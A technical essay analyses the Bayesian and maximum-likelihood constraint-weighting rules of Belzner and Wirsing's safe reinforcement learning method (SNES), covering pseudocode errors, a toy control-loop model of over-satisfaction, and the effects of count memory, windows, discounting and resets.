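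The experiments comparing the two rules allowed one collision per episode and used 12 repetitions. The maximum-likelihood learner stayed within the collision limit more often than required and earned less return. The Bayesian learner again stayed just above the required rate. Belzner and Wirsing present these results as curves, without a table of final values or a statistical test, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. Each run contains enough episodes to measure its overall proportion of safe episodes to within a fraction of a percentage point. Chance variation therefore comes mainly from differences in learning between runs, and 12 repetitions are only a modest sample of those differences.

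The return curves sensibly show safe and violating episodes separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safe episodes earn −20 and violating ones −15 under both rules. A learner that violates the constraint in 15% of episodes would then average −19.25, and one that does so in 5% would average −19.75. The first would look better by half a point even though it followed the particle no better in either kind of episode. Separate curves remove this effect, but they can't remove every effect of selection, because the mix of easy and difficult episodes within each group may differ between the two policies.

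Belzner and Wirsing conclude that the Bayesian version found "a local Pareto optimum" and used the trade-off between return and safety more effectively. The first claim is hard to establish from this comparison because the maximum-likelihood learner was safer but had a lower return, so neither learner beat the other on both measures. Both might lie at different points on the return–safety frontier. One could test whether the maximum-likelihood learner fell below the frontier by training the Bayesian version with a higher required rate, chosen to make the two equally safe, and comparing their returns. If the returns matched, the maximum-likelihood rule would only have led to a safer point than the specification required. If the Bayesian version still achieved a higher return, the maximum-likelihood rule would also have made the learning itself worse.

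### Obstacle Run

Belzner and Wirsing added Obstacle Run in the revised version of their paper and trained the learner on it for 20,000 episodes. Unlike in Particle Dance, the positions and actions are discrete, an episode can end early, and an untrained policy is likely to break the rule. The learner therefore has to recover from a poor early safety record.

The learner still passed the required rate easily, because fast crossings are also fairly safe. At first, its confidence during training was lower than the confidence from separate tests of the current policy, because early failures remain in the counts after the policy has improved. Belzner and Wirsing describe this as the learner underestimating its own ability to satisfy the constraint.

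The two rules were not compared in this environment. A comparison would probably have shown a smaller difference in the final policies, because return and cost mostly favour the same behaviour here, and a learner that puts nearly all the weight on either one will learn to cross quickly. The rules might still have differed in how soon they gave weight to return after the bad start. The evidence that maximum likelihood leads to more caution therefore comes from only one environment, where untrained policies are safe and better performance means more risk.

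### An earlier experiment with a hard switch

SNES grew out of a simpler method that switched completely between reward and safety. The lecture slides *Towards Systematically Engineering Adaptive Systems using Machine-Learning Techniques* (Wirsing, Belzner and Gabor, 2019) describe a robot that has to reach the corner of a grid without hitting a wall. It can take a short, narrow passage or a long, broad one, and it slips in 5% of its moves. The robot learns in parallel the future reward of each action and the probability of a collision. It maximises reward as long as it meets the collision limit, and minimises the probability of a collision when it does not.

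After 100,000 training episodes, they tested the learned policies for 1,000 episodes each:

| Permitted collision probability | Route of the learned policy | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Short | About 30% |
| 0.3 | Long | About 20% |
| 0.1 | Short | More than 30% |

With a limit of 0.5 or 0.3, the robot was safer than it had to be, probably because it had only two routes to choose from. Their collision rates were roughly 20% and 30%, so neither choice could bring the rate up to 50%. A better weighting rule would not change this, because the cause is a lack of intermediate options.

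The test failed when the limit was 0.2 or 0.1. At 0.1, the robot had taken the long passage more often during training, but the learned policy took the short one and exceeded the limit by a wide margin. According to the slides, the method needs another design cycle. If even a well-trained robot collides in about 20% of episodes when it takes the long passage, a limit of 0.1 may also have been impossible to meet.

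SNES replaced the hard switch with a gradual weight, but the Bayesian weight acts almost like a hard switch again late in a long run.

### What the printed algorithm leaves open

Someone who tried to reproduce the comparison from the paper alone would soon run into trouble with the counts. In Belzner and Wirsing's pseudocode, *s* is the running total of safe episodes, and the following line updates the number of violations *v* after each batch of *N* episodes:

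*v* ← *v* + *N* − *s*

This line subtracts all the safe episodes so far from the size of a single batch. Suppose 18 of 20 episodes are safe in each of the first two batches. After the first, *s* is 18 and *v* is 2, which is correct. After the second, *s* is 36 and *v* is 2 + 20 − 36, or −14, although there have been 4 violations. A Beta distribution cannot have a negative parameter, so a program that followed the line literally could not calculate the confidence. The first version of the paper contains the same line.

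One easy fix is to subtract only the safe episodes of the latest batch. Another is to calculate *v* as all episodes so far minus all safe episodes, which gives the same number.

A less harmless repair would be to reset both counts at the start of every batch. However, the pseudocode sets the counts to zero only once, before training begins, and *Towards Systematically Engineering Autonomous Systems using Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Wirsing and Belzner, 2023) describes the confidence as based on the observations made during learning. Under the revised settings, even a perfect batch of 20 gives a confidence of only 0.967, which leaves the Bayesian weight at zero, so with resets the learner would never optimize return. Since the Bayesian learner did learn to follow the particle closely, its counts must have covered more than one batch.

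The same argument would not have settled the matter for the first version, which required a rate of only 0.80. At that rate, a perfect batch gives a confidence of 0.991 and a weight of 0.54, although a single violation reduces the weight to zero. In general, a perfect batch of 20 can reach a confidence of 0.98 only if the required rate is below about 0.83. But a learner that counted this way would have been extremely cautious. At a true rate of 0.80, only about one batch in 87 is perfect, so return would have had almost no weight near the limit. This doesn't fit the reported result, where the proportion of safe episodes also fell close to the bound.

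The printed formula for the maximum-likelihood estimate, *s*/*N*, can exceed 1. The first version of the paper divides by the "number of episodes", which supports the sensible reading. The results also rule out the literal formula, because the learner ended up too safe. If 17 episodes were safe in each of the first two batches, the literal formula would make *w* about 5.7 and the share of cost about −4.7. The learner would then be rewarded for collisions and would be unlikely to become too safe.

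The program might still have used the fraction of safe episodes in the latest batch. That would complicate the comparison, because one rule would then use the whole record and the other only 20 episodes. The average weight would change little at high satisfaction rates. For a policy with a true rate of 0.92, the average *w* is 0.50 with the batch version and 0.47 with a long record. The difference is larger near the limit. At a true rate of 0.85, the average is 0.21 with the batch version and about zero with a long record. Counting by batch would therefore push the learner less strongly away from the limit and probably lead to somewhat less over-satisfaction.

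The two versions of the paper also penalise different things:

| | First version (2020) | Revised version (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Particle Dance | Particle Dance and Obstacle Run |
| Required rate in Particle Dance | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Collisions that add to the cost signal | All | Only those beyond the permitted number |
| Denominator of the maximum-likelihood estimate | Number of episodes | *N*, elsewhere the batch size |

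The third row concerns permitted collisions. The first version subtracts the permitted number of collisions from each episode's total, but then rescales the costs to a mean of zero, which cancels the subtraction. An episode with one permitted collision therefore has a higher rescaled cost than an episode with none, although both satisfy the specification. This gives the learner an incentive to avoid even the collisions that the specification allows.

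The Bayesian learner stayed just above the required rate with both definitions of cost and at both required rates, which is encouraging. However, it is unclear from the description of the plots whether the satisfying proportion covers all episodes so far or only recent ones. In Particle Dance, where the early policies are safe, the proportion over all episodes could stay above 0.85 for a while after the current policy had dropped below it. The Bayesian rule controls this overall proportion directly, so a value close to the limit is expected and is weaker evidence about the policy at the end of training.

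Belzner and Wirsing's remark about the collision plots is also puzzling. They write that violating episodes earn more return but keep collisions "well below the requirement", yet an episode counts as violating only if it has more collisions than permitted. They suggest that smoothing over 100 episodes may explain the low values. But when one collision is permitted, every violating episode has at least one excess collision, so the average excess across violating episodes can't be below one. Perhaps the average includes episodes without violations. This affects how to read the severity of violations in the plots, but doesn't bear directly on which learner was safer.

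Belzner and Wirsing identify a 2021 article in *Science of Computer Programming* as the final version of the paper. Their 2023 chapter describes the Particle Dance experiment again, with the same required rate, confidence and number of episodes, but adds no new comparison with maximum likelihood. No one else seems to have published a replication.

Replicating the experiments with 12 runs for each rule would take less than a day on a laptop. Belzner and Wirsing report that each step took less than a millisecond on one, so a run of 60,000 episodes, which has three million steps, would take at most 50 minutes. The code is public, in a Python repository named psyco on GitHub, and would be a better guide than the pseudocode to how the program counts episodes. Repeating the runs with the batch and running-total versions of the maximum-likelihood estimate, and with several required rates, would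 show how much the result depends on these choices.

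## Why the maximum-likelihood rule settles above the required rate

The return weight *w* and the satisfaction rate form a closed loop. The observed rate sets *w*, *w* makes the next policy more or less cautious, and that policy changes the observed rate. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe constrained reinforcement learning in the same way, with the learning algorithm as the system being controlled, the penalty weight as its input, and the measured cost as its output. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a more elaborate controller for this loop.

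Under the maximum-likelihood rule, the loop cannot settle at the required rate. When exactly 85% of episodes are safe, *w* is zero, so return has no effect on the updates and each one makes the policy safer. The loop can settle only at a higher rate, where return has enough weight to balance cost.

### Where the loop comes to rest

Belzner and Wirsing don't analyse their rules as a loop. The toy model below is new and deliberately simple, and its numbers are predictions, not measurements.

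Suppose that policies differ only in boldness, and that a bolder policy earns more return but breaks the safety rule more often. In each update, the return term pushes towards boldness with strength *a*, and the cost term pushes towards caution with strength *b*:

change in boldness ∝ *w* × *a* − (1 − *w*) × *b*

The policy stops changing when the pushes from return and cost cancel, which happens at the balancing weight *w** = *b*/(*a* + *b*). If the two pushes are equally strong before weighting, *w** is 0.5.

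The maximum-likelihood rule gives a weight of 0.5 only when the observed rate is halfway between 85% and 100%. In general,

resting rate = *p_req* + *w** × (1 − *p_req*)

which is 92.5% here. Suppose the policy is safe in 97% of episodes. Then *w* is 0.8, the net push is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the policy becomes bolder. At 94%, *w* is 0.6 and the net push has fallen to 0.2. At 92.5% it is zero. If the rate drops to 90%, *w* is 1/3, the cost term is the stronger one, and the policy moves back up. With equal pulls, the learner always ends up committing half the violations it is allowed, so a required rate of 80%, as in the first version of the paper, would lead to 90%.

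The Bayesian rule gives a weight of 0.5 when the confidence is 0.99. After 60,000 episodes, an observed rate of 85.3% is enough to reach that confidence, so return still has its full weight at 92.5% and the policy continues to take more risk. As the record grows, the average rate at which the policy settles approaches 85%.

That average covers the whole record, and the current policy can be even closer to the limit. To hold the confidence at 0.99, the surplus of safe episodes has to grow with the square root of *n*, so each new episode needs to add less to it than the last. At any point, a new episode needs to add only half the average surplus per episode so far. After 60,000 episodes, the record would stand at 85.34%, while the current policy would need a rate of only 85.17%.

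### How much depends on the equal pull

Stooke and colleagues give some support for a balancing weight of 0.5. At the best policy on the limit, the gradients of return and cost point in the same direction, and the ratio of their lengths is the correct penalty weight. If an algorithm rescales the two gradients to equal length, the correct penalty weight becomes 1, which corresponds to a return weight of 0.5. Stooke and colleagues tested this kind of rescaling by multiplying all rewards in a navigation task by 10 or by 0.1. The learning curves differed dramatically without rescaling but were nearly identical with it.

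SNES, however, rescales the scores of the 20 variants, not the gradients. Each term's influence on the update then depends on how closely it follows changes in the policy's parameters rather than luck in the episode. Collisions probably depend more on luck than average distance does, so the cost term would have less influence and the rate would settle below 92.5%.

Batches without violations further weaken the effect of cost, because they contain no information about which variants are more dangerous. At a true rate of 92.5%, about 21% of batches have no violations. If cost has no effect in those batches and as strong an effect as return in the others, the resting rate falls to about 91.8%.

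The next table shows how the resting rate changes with the relative strength of the two terms.

| Pull of return relative to cost | Balancing weight *w** | Maximum likelihood | Bayesian, average over 60,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 0.67 | 95.0% | 85.36% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 92.5% | 85.34% |
| Twice as strong | 0.33 | 90.0% | 85.32% |

The 92.5% figure is therefore only approximate, but as long as return and cost conflict, *w** is above zero and the maximum-likelihood rule settles above the required rate. The relative strength of the terms hardly affects the Bayesian rule.

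Without rescaling, the range could be much wider. Spoor and colleagues trained policies with fixed penalty weights from 0.1 to 10 and found that the best value depended strongly on the task. The maximum-likelihood rule would settle at 86.4% in a task that balances at a penalty weight of 10 (*w** = 0.09) and at 98.6% in one that balances at 0.1 (*w** = 0.91). The rule would exceed the required rate most in the tasks that need the lightest penalty, because it can reduce the penalty only after the policy has become very safe.

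The model doesn't apply where return and cost favour the same behaviour, as they mostly do in Obstacle Run.

### Proportional control and its steady-state error

Control engineers see the same kind of gap. A heater might supply 500 watts for each degree the room is below 20 °C. At 20 °C the heater is off, so the room cools. If the room loses 1,000 watts through its walls, the temperature settles at 18 °C even though the heater works as designed, because it supplies 1,000 watts only when the room is two degrees too cold.

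Engineers call the remaining gap a steady-state error or offset. The textbook page *Proportional-only Offset* explains that external loads usually cause it. Here the load is the heat loss, and in a safe learner it is the constant pull of return. The offset equals the output needed to balance the load, divided by the gain, which is the change in output per unit of error.

Peng and colleagues apply this to a common way of enforcing chance constraints. The penalty method leaves return alone while the policy meets the required rate. Below that rate, it applies a penalty weight equal to the shortfall times a gain, *K*. At exactly the required rate the penalty is zero, so return pulls the policy down. The policy comes to rest when

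shortfall = λ* / *K*

where λ* is the penalty weight that balances return and cost. An earlier paper by the same group, Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, says directly that a small penalty leaves the constraint unsatisfied.

Their experiments show the effect. A simulated car had to follow another closely while staying more than two metres away for all 40 steps, with a probability of at least 90% in one test and 99.9% in another. They tried the penalty method with gains of 12 and 80. In the earlier paper, they also rescaled the safety gradient to the length of the return gradient, which makes λ* equal to 1. The formula then predicts a shortfall of 8.3 percentage points for the gain of 12 and 1.25 for the gain of 80. Both settings missed both requirements. The penalty method with a gain of 12 earned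 more reward than the group's proposed method because it broke the constraint more often, and with a gain of 80 it oscillated.

The maximum-likelihood rule makes the opposite error for the same reason. The share of each update that goes to cost is

1 − *w* = observed violation rate / 0.15

as long as the observed violation rate is at most 15%. This is a proportional controller with a target of zero violations, and it becomes weaker as the policy approaches that target. It stops short of the target by 7.5 percentage points, which leaves it 7.5 points above the requirement. The penalty method uses the required rate as its target and stops below it.

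Interior-point methods also settle on the safe side of the limit. They add to the return a logarithmic barrier that falls steeply as the policy nears the limit. If the barrier is log(slack)/*t*, where slack is the distance to the limit and *t* sets the sharpness, its slope is 1/(*t* × slack), and the policy settles at a slack of 1/(*t* × λ*). A sharper barrier brings the policy closer to the limit but never onto it, and Stooke and colleagues note that the solutions are suboptimal in theory.

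Shifting the controller's output is a simple way to remove an offset. If *w* were 0.5 at an observed rate of 85% and varied around that value as the rate changed, a learner with equal pulls would settle at 85%. This works only if the balancing weight is known in advance and stays the same. The usual remedy in control engineering is to let the weight accumulate past errors until the error is gone, as the standard multiplier updates do.

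### Separating the estimate from the ramp

Each rule has two parts. The first summarises the record as a number, either an estimated rate or a confidence. The second, the ramp, turns that number into a weight. Belzner and Wirsing changed both parts at once, but each can be changed separately in the toy model.

Replacing the maximum-likelihood estimate *s*/*n* with the Bayesian posterior mean, (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), would barely change the result if the learner kept the linear ramp from 85% to 100%. After 1,000 episodes, the learner would settle at an observed rate of 92.6% instead of 92.5%, which is slightly more cautious. After 60,000 episodes, the difference would be negligible.

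A learner that kept the maximum-likelihood estimate but had a steeper ramp, with *w* rising from 0 at 85% to 1 at 86%, would settle at 85.5%. In general, the excess over the required rate is *w** times the width of the ramp. Like the original, this modified learner uses no information about confidence, but nearly all of the over-satisfaction is gone.

The Bayesian ramp automatically steepens as the record grows. After 1,000 episodes, the Bayesian weight near the balancing point changes about 18 times as fast with the observed rate as the maximum-likelihood weight does. After 60,000 episodes, it changes nearly 140 times as fast. A classical significance test would have the same effect.

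Requiring high confidence makes the learner more cautious. If the required confidence were zero, the Bayesian formula would reduce to *w* = *c_sat*. With equal pulls, the learner would then settle at a confidence of one half, which corresponds to an observed rate of almost exactly 85%. Requiring a confidence of 0.98 raises the observed rate by about a third of a percentage point after 60,000 episodes and by 2.6 points after 1,000.

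There is also some experimental evidence that a steep response to a point estimate works. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses the steepest response possible, a switch. At each iteration, it estimates the expected cost of the current policy. If the estimate is below the limit plus a small tolerance, the next update improves only return. Otherwise, it reduces only cost. The algorithm uses no prior, posterior or measure of confidence.

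Xu and colleagues tested their switch on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two cost limits and ten random seeds. With the switch, the costs followed the limits "almost exactly". A standard learner with an adaptive multiplier sometimes enforced the limits too strongly and sometimes too weakly, and it achieved a lower return. They had tuned the step size of that multiplier, while the switch worked over a wide range of tolerances.

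They also proved that, for policies stored as a table, both the loss of return and the excess cost shrink in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* iterations. The proof covers a policy drawn at random from the iterations in which the estimated costs were acceptable. This matters for a switching learner because its last policy might have just gone over the limit.

This is encouraging for the toy model but not conclusive. The limits were on expected cost, not on the probability of a violation, and Xu and colleagues compared their switch with an accumulating multiplier instead of a gentle ramp. Their result shows that a learner can stay close to a limit without calculating confidence, but the confidence calculation may still have made a difference in Particle Dance.

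Near the limit, however, small errors in the estimate can make a switching algorithm alternate constantly between increasing return and reducing cost. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) uses a second threshold to prevent this. After a violation, the learner reduces cost until it is somewhat below the limit, and only then goes back to increasing return. The method deliberately over-satisfies the constraint slightly so that it switches less often.

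Rapid changes in the weight can also hurt learning. In one of Stooke and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot had to press buttons while avoiding hazards. When they made the penalty weight respond very quickly, costs stayed under control, but long-term return fell because the weight kept jumping between its extremes. A steadier weight let the robot learn from the reward at every iteration. The Bayesian weight might cause a similar loss late in a long run. If it did in Particle Dance, the gain from staying close to the limit was larger, because the Bayesian learner still earned more reward.

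### The effect of batch noise

The weight can't be negative, so noise in the estimate raises the average weight. This matters most if the program used the fraction of safe episodes in the latest batch of 20, as the printed formula might suggest.

Consider a policy with a true rate of exactly 85%. A batch contains 18 safe episodes with probability 0.229, 19 with probability 0.137, and 20 with probability 0.039. The corresponding weights are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In the remaining 60% of batches the weight is zero. The average is

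0.229 × 1/3 + 0.137 × 2/3 + 0.039 × 1 ≈ 0.21

Without the cut-off at zero, negative weights in the bad batches would cancel the positive ones and the average would be exactly zero.

The effect shrinks as each estimate uses more episodes. Peng and colleagues estimate the satisfaction rate from 4,096 simulated episodes each time, which would reduce the average weight at the limit to about 0.015. With a running total of episodes, that weight would be about 0.03 after 1,000 episodes and 0.004 after 60,000.

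Clipping therefore cannot explain why the maximum-likelihood learner was too safe, and it hardly moves the resting point. The average weight in the batch version reaches 0.5 at a true rate of about 92.0%, compared with 92.5% for a long record.

Noise could still have lowered the return by making the weight fluctuate between batches. At a true rate of 92%, the batch weight would be 0 in 21% of batches, 1/3 in 27%, 2/3 in 33% and 1 in 19%. If SNES reacts to a fluctuating weight as Stooke and colleagues' robot did, the maximum-likelihood learner would have had a lower return than an equally safe learner with a steady weight. The running-total version would not have this problem.

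### Confidence or steepness

Belzner and Wirsing offer a different explanation, which is that the maximum-likelihood rule "does not account for confidence in its result". They argue that confidence is highly informative for finding the best trade-off between return and safety.

Ignoring confidence probably does not explain why the maximum-likelihood rule settles several percentage points above the required rate. After 60,000 episodes, the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.15 percentage points, so the error from treating the estimate as exact is far too small to account for the excess. With few episodes, the error is larger, but it often goes in the opposite direction, because a lucky start leads the rule to drop cost altogether.

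Their explanation has some merit if it is about the signal rather than the uncertainty. Confidence provides a ramp that is shallow when there are few episodes and steepens as they accumulate. A designer who uses a point estimate has to choose the ramp's width by hand. A width of one percentage point makes sense for a record of 60,000 episodes, but with only 20, each episode changes the estimate by five points, so the ramp would mostly respond to chance. The Bayesian rule adjusts the width automatically, as would a significance test.

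A third possibility is that the maximum-likelihood learner had not finished learning. Untrained policies in Particle Dance are safe, so both learners approach the limit from above. In the toy model, the maximum-likelihood learner slows down as it nears 92.5%, so it could look settled if training stopped early. The Bayesian learner keeps moving at full speed until it is almost at 85%. Starting some runs from a policy that violates the rule too often would show whether the maximum-likelihood learner had settled or was still learning. If it had settled, it should end at roughly the same rate from either side.

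A few small changes to the public code could test the other explanations. The table gives the toy model's predictions for equal pulls, running totals and 60,000 episodes.

| Version of the learner | Predicted resting average |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, as published | 92.5% |
| Posterior mean with the same ramp | 92.5% |
| Maximum likelihood with a ramp from 85% to 86% | 85.5% |
| Maximum likelihood with *p_req* set to 0.70 in the formula | 85.0% |
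| Maximum likelihood with the rescaled cost doubled | 95.0% |
| Bayesian, as published | 85.3% |
| Confidence from a significance test | 85.3% |
| Bayesian, with the counts scaled down to a total of 1,000 | 87.6% |

The steeper ramp is the most direct test. If the cause is confidence, a learner without the confidence calculation should remain too safe, or become unstable, however steep the ramp is. If the cause is steepness, the over-satisfaction should shrink in proportion to the ramp's width. Testing several widths would be more convincing than testing one. The last row tests the same idea by keeping the confidence calculation but stopping it from sharpening beyond 1,000 episodes.

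The version with *p_req* set to 0.70 is the easiest to run because it changes only one number. It would also make the two learners about equally safe, so any remaining difference in return would point to something the toy model leaves out.

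## Counts from earlier policies and the length of memory

The toy model treated the record as describing the current policy, which is reasonable only once the policy has stopped changing. The Beta posterior assumes a single satisfaction rate applies to all *n* episodes. But SNES updates the policy after every 20 episodes, so a Particle Dance run of 60,000 episodes passes through 3,000 policies.

If the rate varies between episodes, the expected number of safe episodes is the sum of the individual rates, and the count varies slightly less than it would at a constant rate with the same average. *c_sat* is therefore still roughly the confidence that the average rate over all of training has been above the requirement. The current policy may be much better or much worse than that average. Belzner and Wirsing list as a limitation that the policy changes while the learner collects the counts, and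 that the counts in turn change the policy, so they advise care in reading any estimate made during training. Their separate tests of a fixed policy avoid this problem.

### Stored credit

Suppose a learner keeps the safety rule in 90% of its first 30,000 episodes, with a required rate of 85%. Its surplus is 27,000 − 25,500, or 1,500 safe episodes more than required. The policy then drops to 80%. Each further episode reduces the surplus by 0.05 on average, and the Bayesian weight on return reaches zero when the surplus is only 2.05 standard errors above zero:

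1,500 − 0.05*m* = 2.05 × √(0.1275 × (30,000 + *m*))

The solution is *m* ≈ 26,500. Throughout these episodes the policy is well below the required rate, and it breaks the rule in about 5,300 of them, while the specification would have allowed 3,975. The weight also falls with little warning, staying above 0.9 for the first 25,200 episodes and then dropping to zero within about 1,300 more, or 65 policy updates.

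Under the maximum-likelihood rule, the weight takes even longer to reach zero (30,000 episodes), but it starts at only 1/3 and halves within 10,000 episodes. With equal pulls from return and cost, a weight of 1/3 already pushes the policy towards safety. This excess caution means the learner would be unlikely to drop to 80% in the first place, so its long memory would matter less.

Stored credit can easily build up in Particle Dance because untrained policies there are safe. In an invented example, if the first 5,000 episodes were safe 98% of the time, the learner could then run at 80% for about 11,100 episodes before return lost all its weight. One of Belzner and Wirsing's results fits this pattern. In their separate tests, confidence in the current policy rose during training, yet they warn that SNES "may still produce policies that eventually violate the specification". They attribute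 this to the conflict between return and safety. Stored credit would be a more specific cause, since it allows the policy to cross the limit without an immediate response.

Theorists know this pattern as the cancellation of errors. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish two ways of adding up violations over *K* episodes. If *V_k* is the expected cost of the policy in episode *k* and *d* is the limit, then

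weak violation = Σ (*V_k* − *d*)

strong violation = Σ max(0, *V_k* − *d*)

In the weak sum, very safe episodes offset unsafe ones. In the example above, with cost equal to 1 for each episode that breaks the rule, the weak sum after all 56,500 episodes is −175, so the learner appears to be within its limit. The strong sum is 1,325. (*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls the two sums "cancel" and "hard" violation.)

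Most guarantees for learners with an adaptive multiplier ensure only a small weak sum. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that earlier algorithms of this type could be unsafe in half of their episodes and still satisfy their guarantees. The same limitation applies when the multiplier responds to measured costs. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that the long-run average cost meets the limit if the multiplier grows more slowly than linearly, but adds that this doesn't bound the number of violating episodes.

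Müller and colleagues prove that a different algorithm can keep the strong sum from growing faster than √*K*, up to logarithmic factors, so the share of episodes with a violation of any fixed size shrinks to zero. Their algorithm needs a finite set of states and actions and starts from a policy already known to be strictly safe, neither of which SNES has.

Whether cancellation matters depends on what the limit is for. If training happens in the real world and every collision does the same damage, it is sensible to limit the average over all of training, and using an early surplus later is legitimate. If training happens in a simulator and only the final policy will be used, the early surplus is irrelevant. SNES is closer to the second case, since its purpose is to produce a policy that will pass verification.

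### A bad start

A poor early record has the opposite effect. In Obstacle Run the required rate is 90%, and untrained policies usually break the rule. Suppose half of the first 1,000 episodes are safe, 400 fewer than required. If the policy then jumps to 97%, it makes up 7 of these per 100 episodes. The maximum-likelihood weight stays at zero for another 5,700 episodes and the Bayesian weight for about 6,500, nearly a third of the 20,000-episode run. If the record had instead begun with the improved policy, the confidence would already be 0.993 after 100 episodes, 97 of them safe.

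Such a delay does little harm in Obstacle Run, where behaviour that raises return mostly also lowers cost. In a task where the two goals conflict, hundreds of updates on cost alone could make the policy much more cautious than necessary.

### The policy in the counts and the policy in use

Even counts from only the latest batch would describe slightly different policies from the one a user would deploy, because SNES runs its episodes with noisy variants of the current policy and the user would deploy it without the noise. The noise is about 45 times the size of a typical update, so a variant in the current batch can be further from the current policy than the policy from several dozen updates ago is.

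Suppose the noise lowers the satisfaction rate by three percentage points. A learner that holds the counted rate at 85.3% would then produce a policy whose rate without the noise is 88.3%, and it would lose some return without the training record showing why. If the noise instead raised the rate by three points, the deployed policy would have a rate of 82.3% and violate the specification, while the learner's confidence stayed above 0.98. Changing the memory length can't correct either error, so the learner has to test the policy without the noise, or the user has to deploy the policy with it.

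Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues measured a similar gap for return in *PyDSMC*. They trained agents on standard tasks and, after every training step, ran separate evaluation episodes without exploration. The usual training curve, a sliding average of recent episodes, mostly fell outside the confidence interval of the evaluation. The two curves also peaked at different times, so an agent chosen at the peak of the training curve was substantially worse than the best one available. The researchers attribute the gap to exploration, small samples and changes in the policy during sampling. They had to search to find a few cases where the curves agreed. Violation rates might behave differently from returns, but all three causes apply to them too.

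### Windows and discounted counts

A sliding window is the easiest way to shorten the memory. The learner keeps only the last *W* episodes and calculates the weight from the safe episodes *s_W* and violations *v_W* among them, so the posterior becomes Beta(*s_W* + 1, *v_W* + 1). The earlier formula for the rate that gives return half the weight still applies, with *W* in place of *n*. Because *W* is fixed, that rate no longer approaches the requirement as training continues. The table shows the trade-off for the same fall from 90% to 80%.

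| Window | Rate for half weight | Episodes at 80% before the weight reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | None (already zero at 90%) |
| 500 | 88.7% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 87.6% | 270 |
| 5,000 | 86.2% | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 85.8% | 4,300 |
| Whole record of 30,000 | 85.5% | 26,500 |

With a window of 100 episodes, the Bayesian rule reaches half weight when about 93% of episodes are safe, and the maximum-likelihood rule at 92.5%, so the Bayesian rule no longer has an advantage. It would also be less steady. Its weight is 0 with 92 safe episodes in the window, 0.45 with 93, 0.79 with 94 and 0.93 with 95, and chance alone moves the count by two or three. Over the same range, the maximum-likelihood weight rises only from 0.47 to 0.67. Bringing the safe rate needed for half weight within one percentage point of the requirement takes a window of about 6,900 episodes, or 345 policy updates.

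One solution is to drop the required confidence, which brings the rate for half weight back to about 85% for any window length. This leaves the learner with no safety margin against chance, but the earlier margin was smaller than it seemed, because the 98% applied to an average over past policies.

Discounting is a smoother alternative. Before each new episode, the learner multiplies both counts by a factor γ slightly below 1:

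*s* ← γ*s* + 1 if the episode was safe, otherwise γ*s*

*v* ← γ*v* + 1 if it was not, otherwise γ*v*

*Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (Raj and Kalyani, 2017) uses these updates for bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success. As in *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023), the effective number of episodes is the sum of the discount factors, which approaches 1/(1 − γ), or 1,000 for γ = 0.999. SNES could get the same memory by multiplying its counts by 0.98 before each batch of 20 episodes. After the fall to 80%, the weight would reach zero in about 310 episodes, close to the 270 it would take with a window of 1,000 episodes.

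As Raj and Kalyani show, discounting leaves the estimated rate almost unchanged but widens the posterior. Halving a record of 880 safe episodes and 120 violations keeps the observed rate of safe episodes at 88% and doesn't change the maximum-likelihood weight, but it lowers the confidence from 0.996 to about 0.97 and the Bayesian weight from 0.82 to zero. In a bandit problem, the wider posterior leads the program to retry options it has neglected, but under the Bayesian rule it makes the learner more cautious.

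Discounting can also overstate the uncertainty due to chance. With γ = 0.999, a discounted average fluctuates about as much as a plain average of 2,000 episodes, but the posterior is as wide as it would be for 1,000. The extra width might be useful as an allowance for changes in the policy, but the formula doesn't tie its size to how fast the policy changes.

A more principled method starts from a model of the drift. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) explains that a posterior built for a changing quantity gives old data less weight without a separate discount, and illustrates this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements. Suppose the satisfaction rate is near 85% and drifts randomly with a standard deviation of one percentage point per 1,000 episodes. The filter's memory is then roughly 1,100 episodes,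 and the half-weight rate is about 87.5%. If the same drift takes 10,000 episodes, the memory is about 3,600 episodes and the half-weight rate is 86.4%.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) includes a simulation in which a program that treated success rates as constant became less effective as the rates drifted, while one that allowed for drift kept performing reasonably well. A learner's constraint-satisfaction rate is harder to model because the penalty weight pushes it in a definite direction, quickly at first and then more slowly, instead of leaving it to drift at random. A fixed memory length is therefore likely to be too long early in training and too short later.

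### Resets and fresh episodes

The learner could also clear its counts occasionally, for example when a separate test contradicts them. Under the Bayesian rule, each reset sets the return weight to zero until the new record is convincing, which takes about 215 episodes for a policy at 90%, 1,350 at 87% and 5,400 at 86%. Frequent resets would therefore push the policy well away from the limit. Under the maximum-likelihood rule, resets carry the opposite risk, because one lucky batch after a reset removes cost from the update.

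In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an already trained policy adjusts its multiplier after every episode, in proportion to how far that episode's cost was above or below the budget. The multiplier restarts at zero in each deployment, so nothing carries over from earlier tasks and each deployment begins with no penalty. A Bayesian learner with cleared counts would still begin with the penalty from its prior.

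Only fresh test episodes run with the unperturbed policy avoid both old counts and noise. Belzner and Wirsing already run up to 1,000 such episodes after every 1,000 training episodes, but don't use the results to set the weight. If each test ran all 1,000 episodes, using the results this way would add no episodes, but the policy would still change 50 times between tests. Running 1,000 test episodes before every update would give an almost current estimate, but would multiply the number of episodes by 51. Their test would also have to change, because it stops as soon as the confidence reaches 0.98, when the weight is still close to zero.

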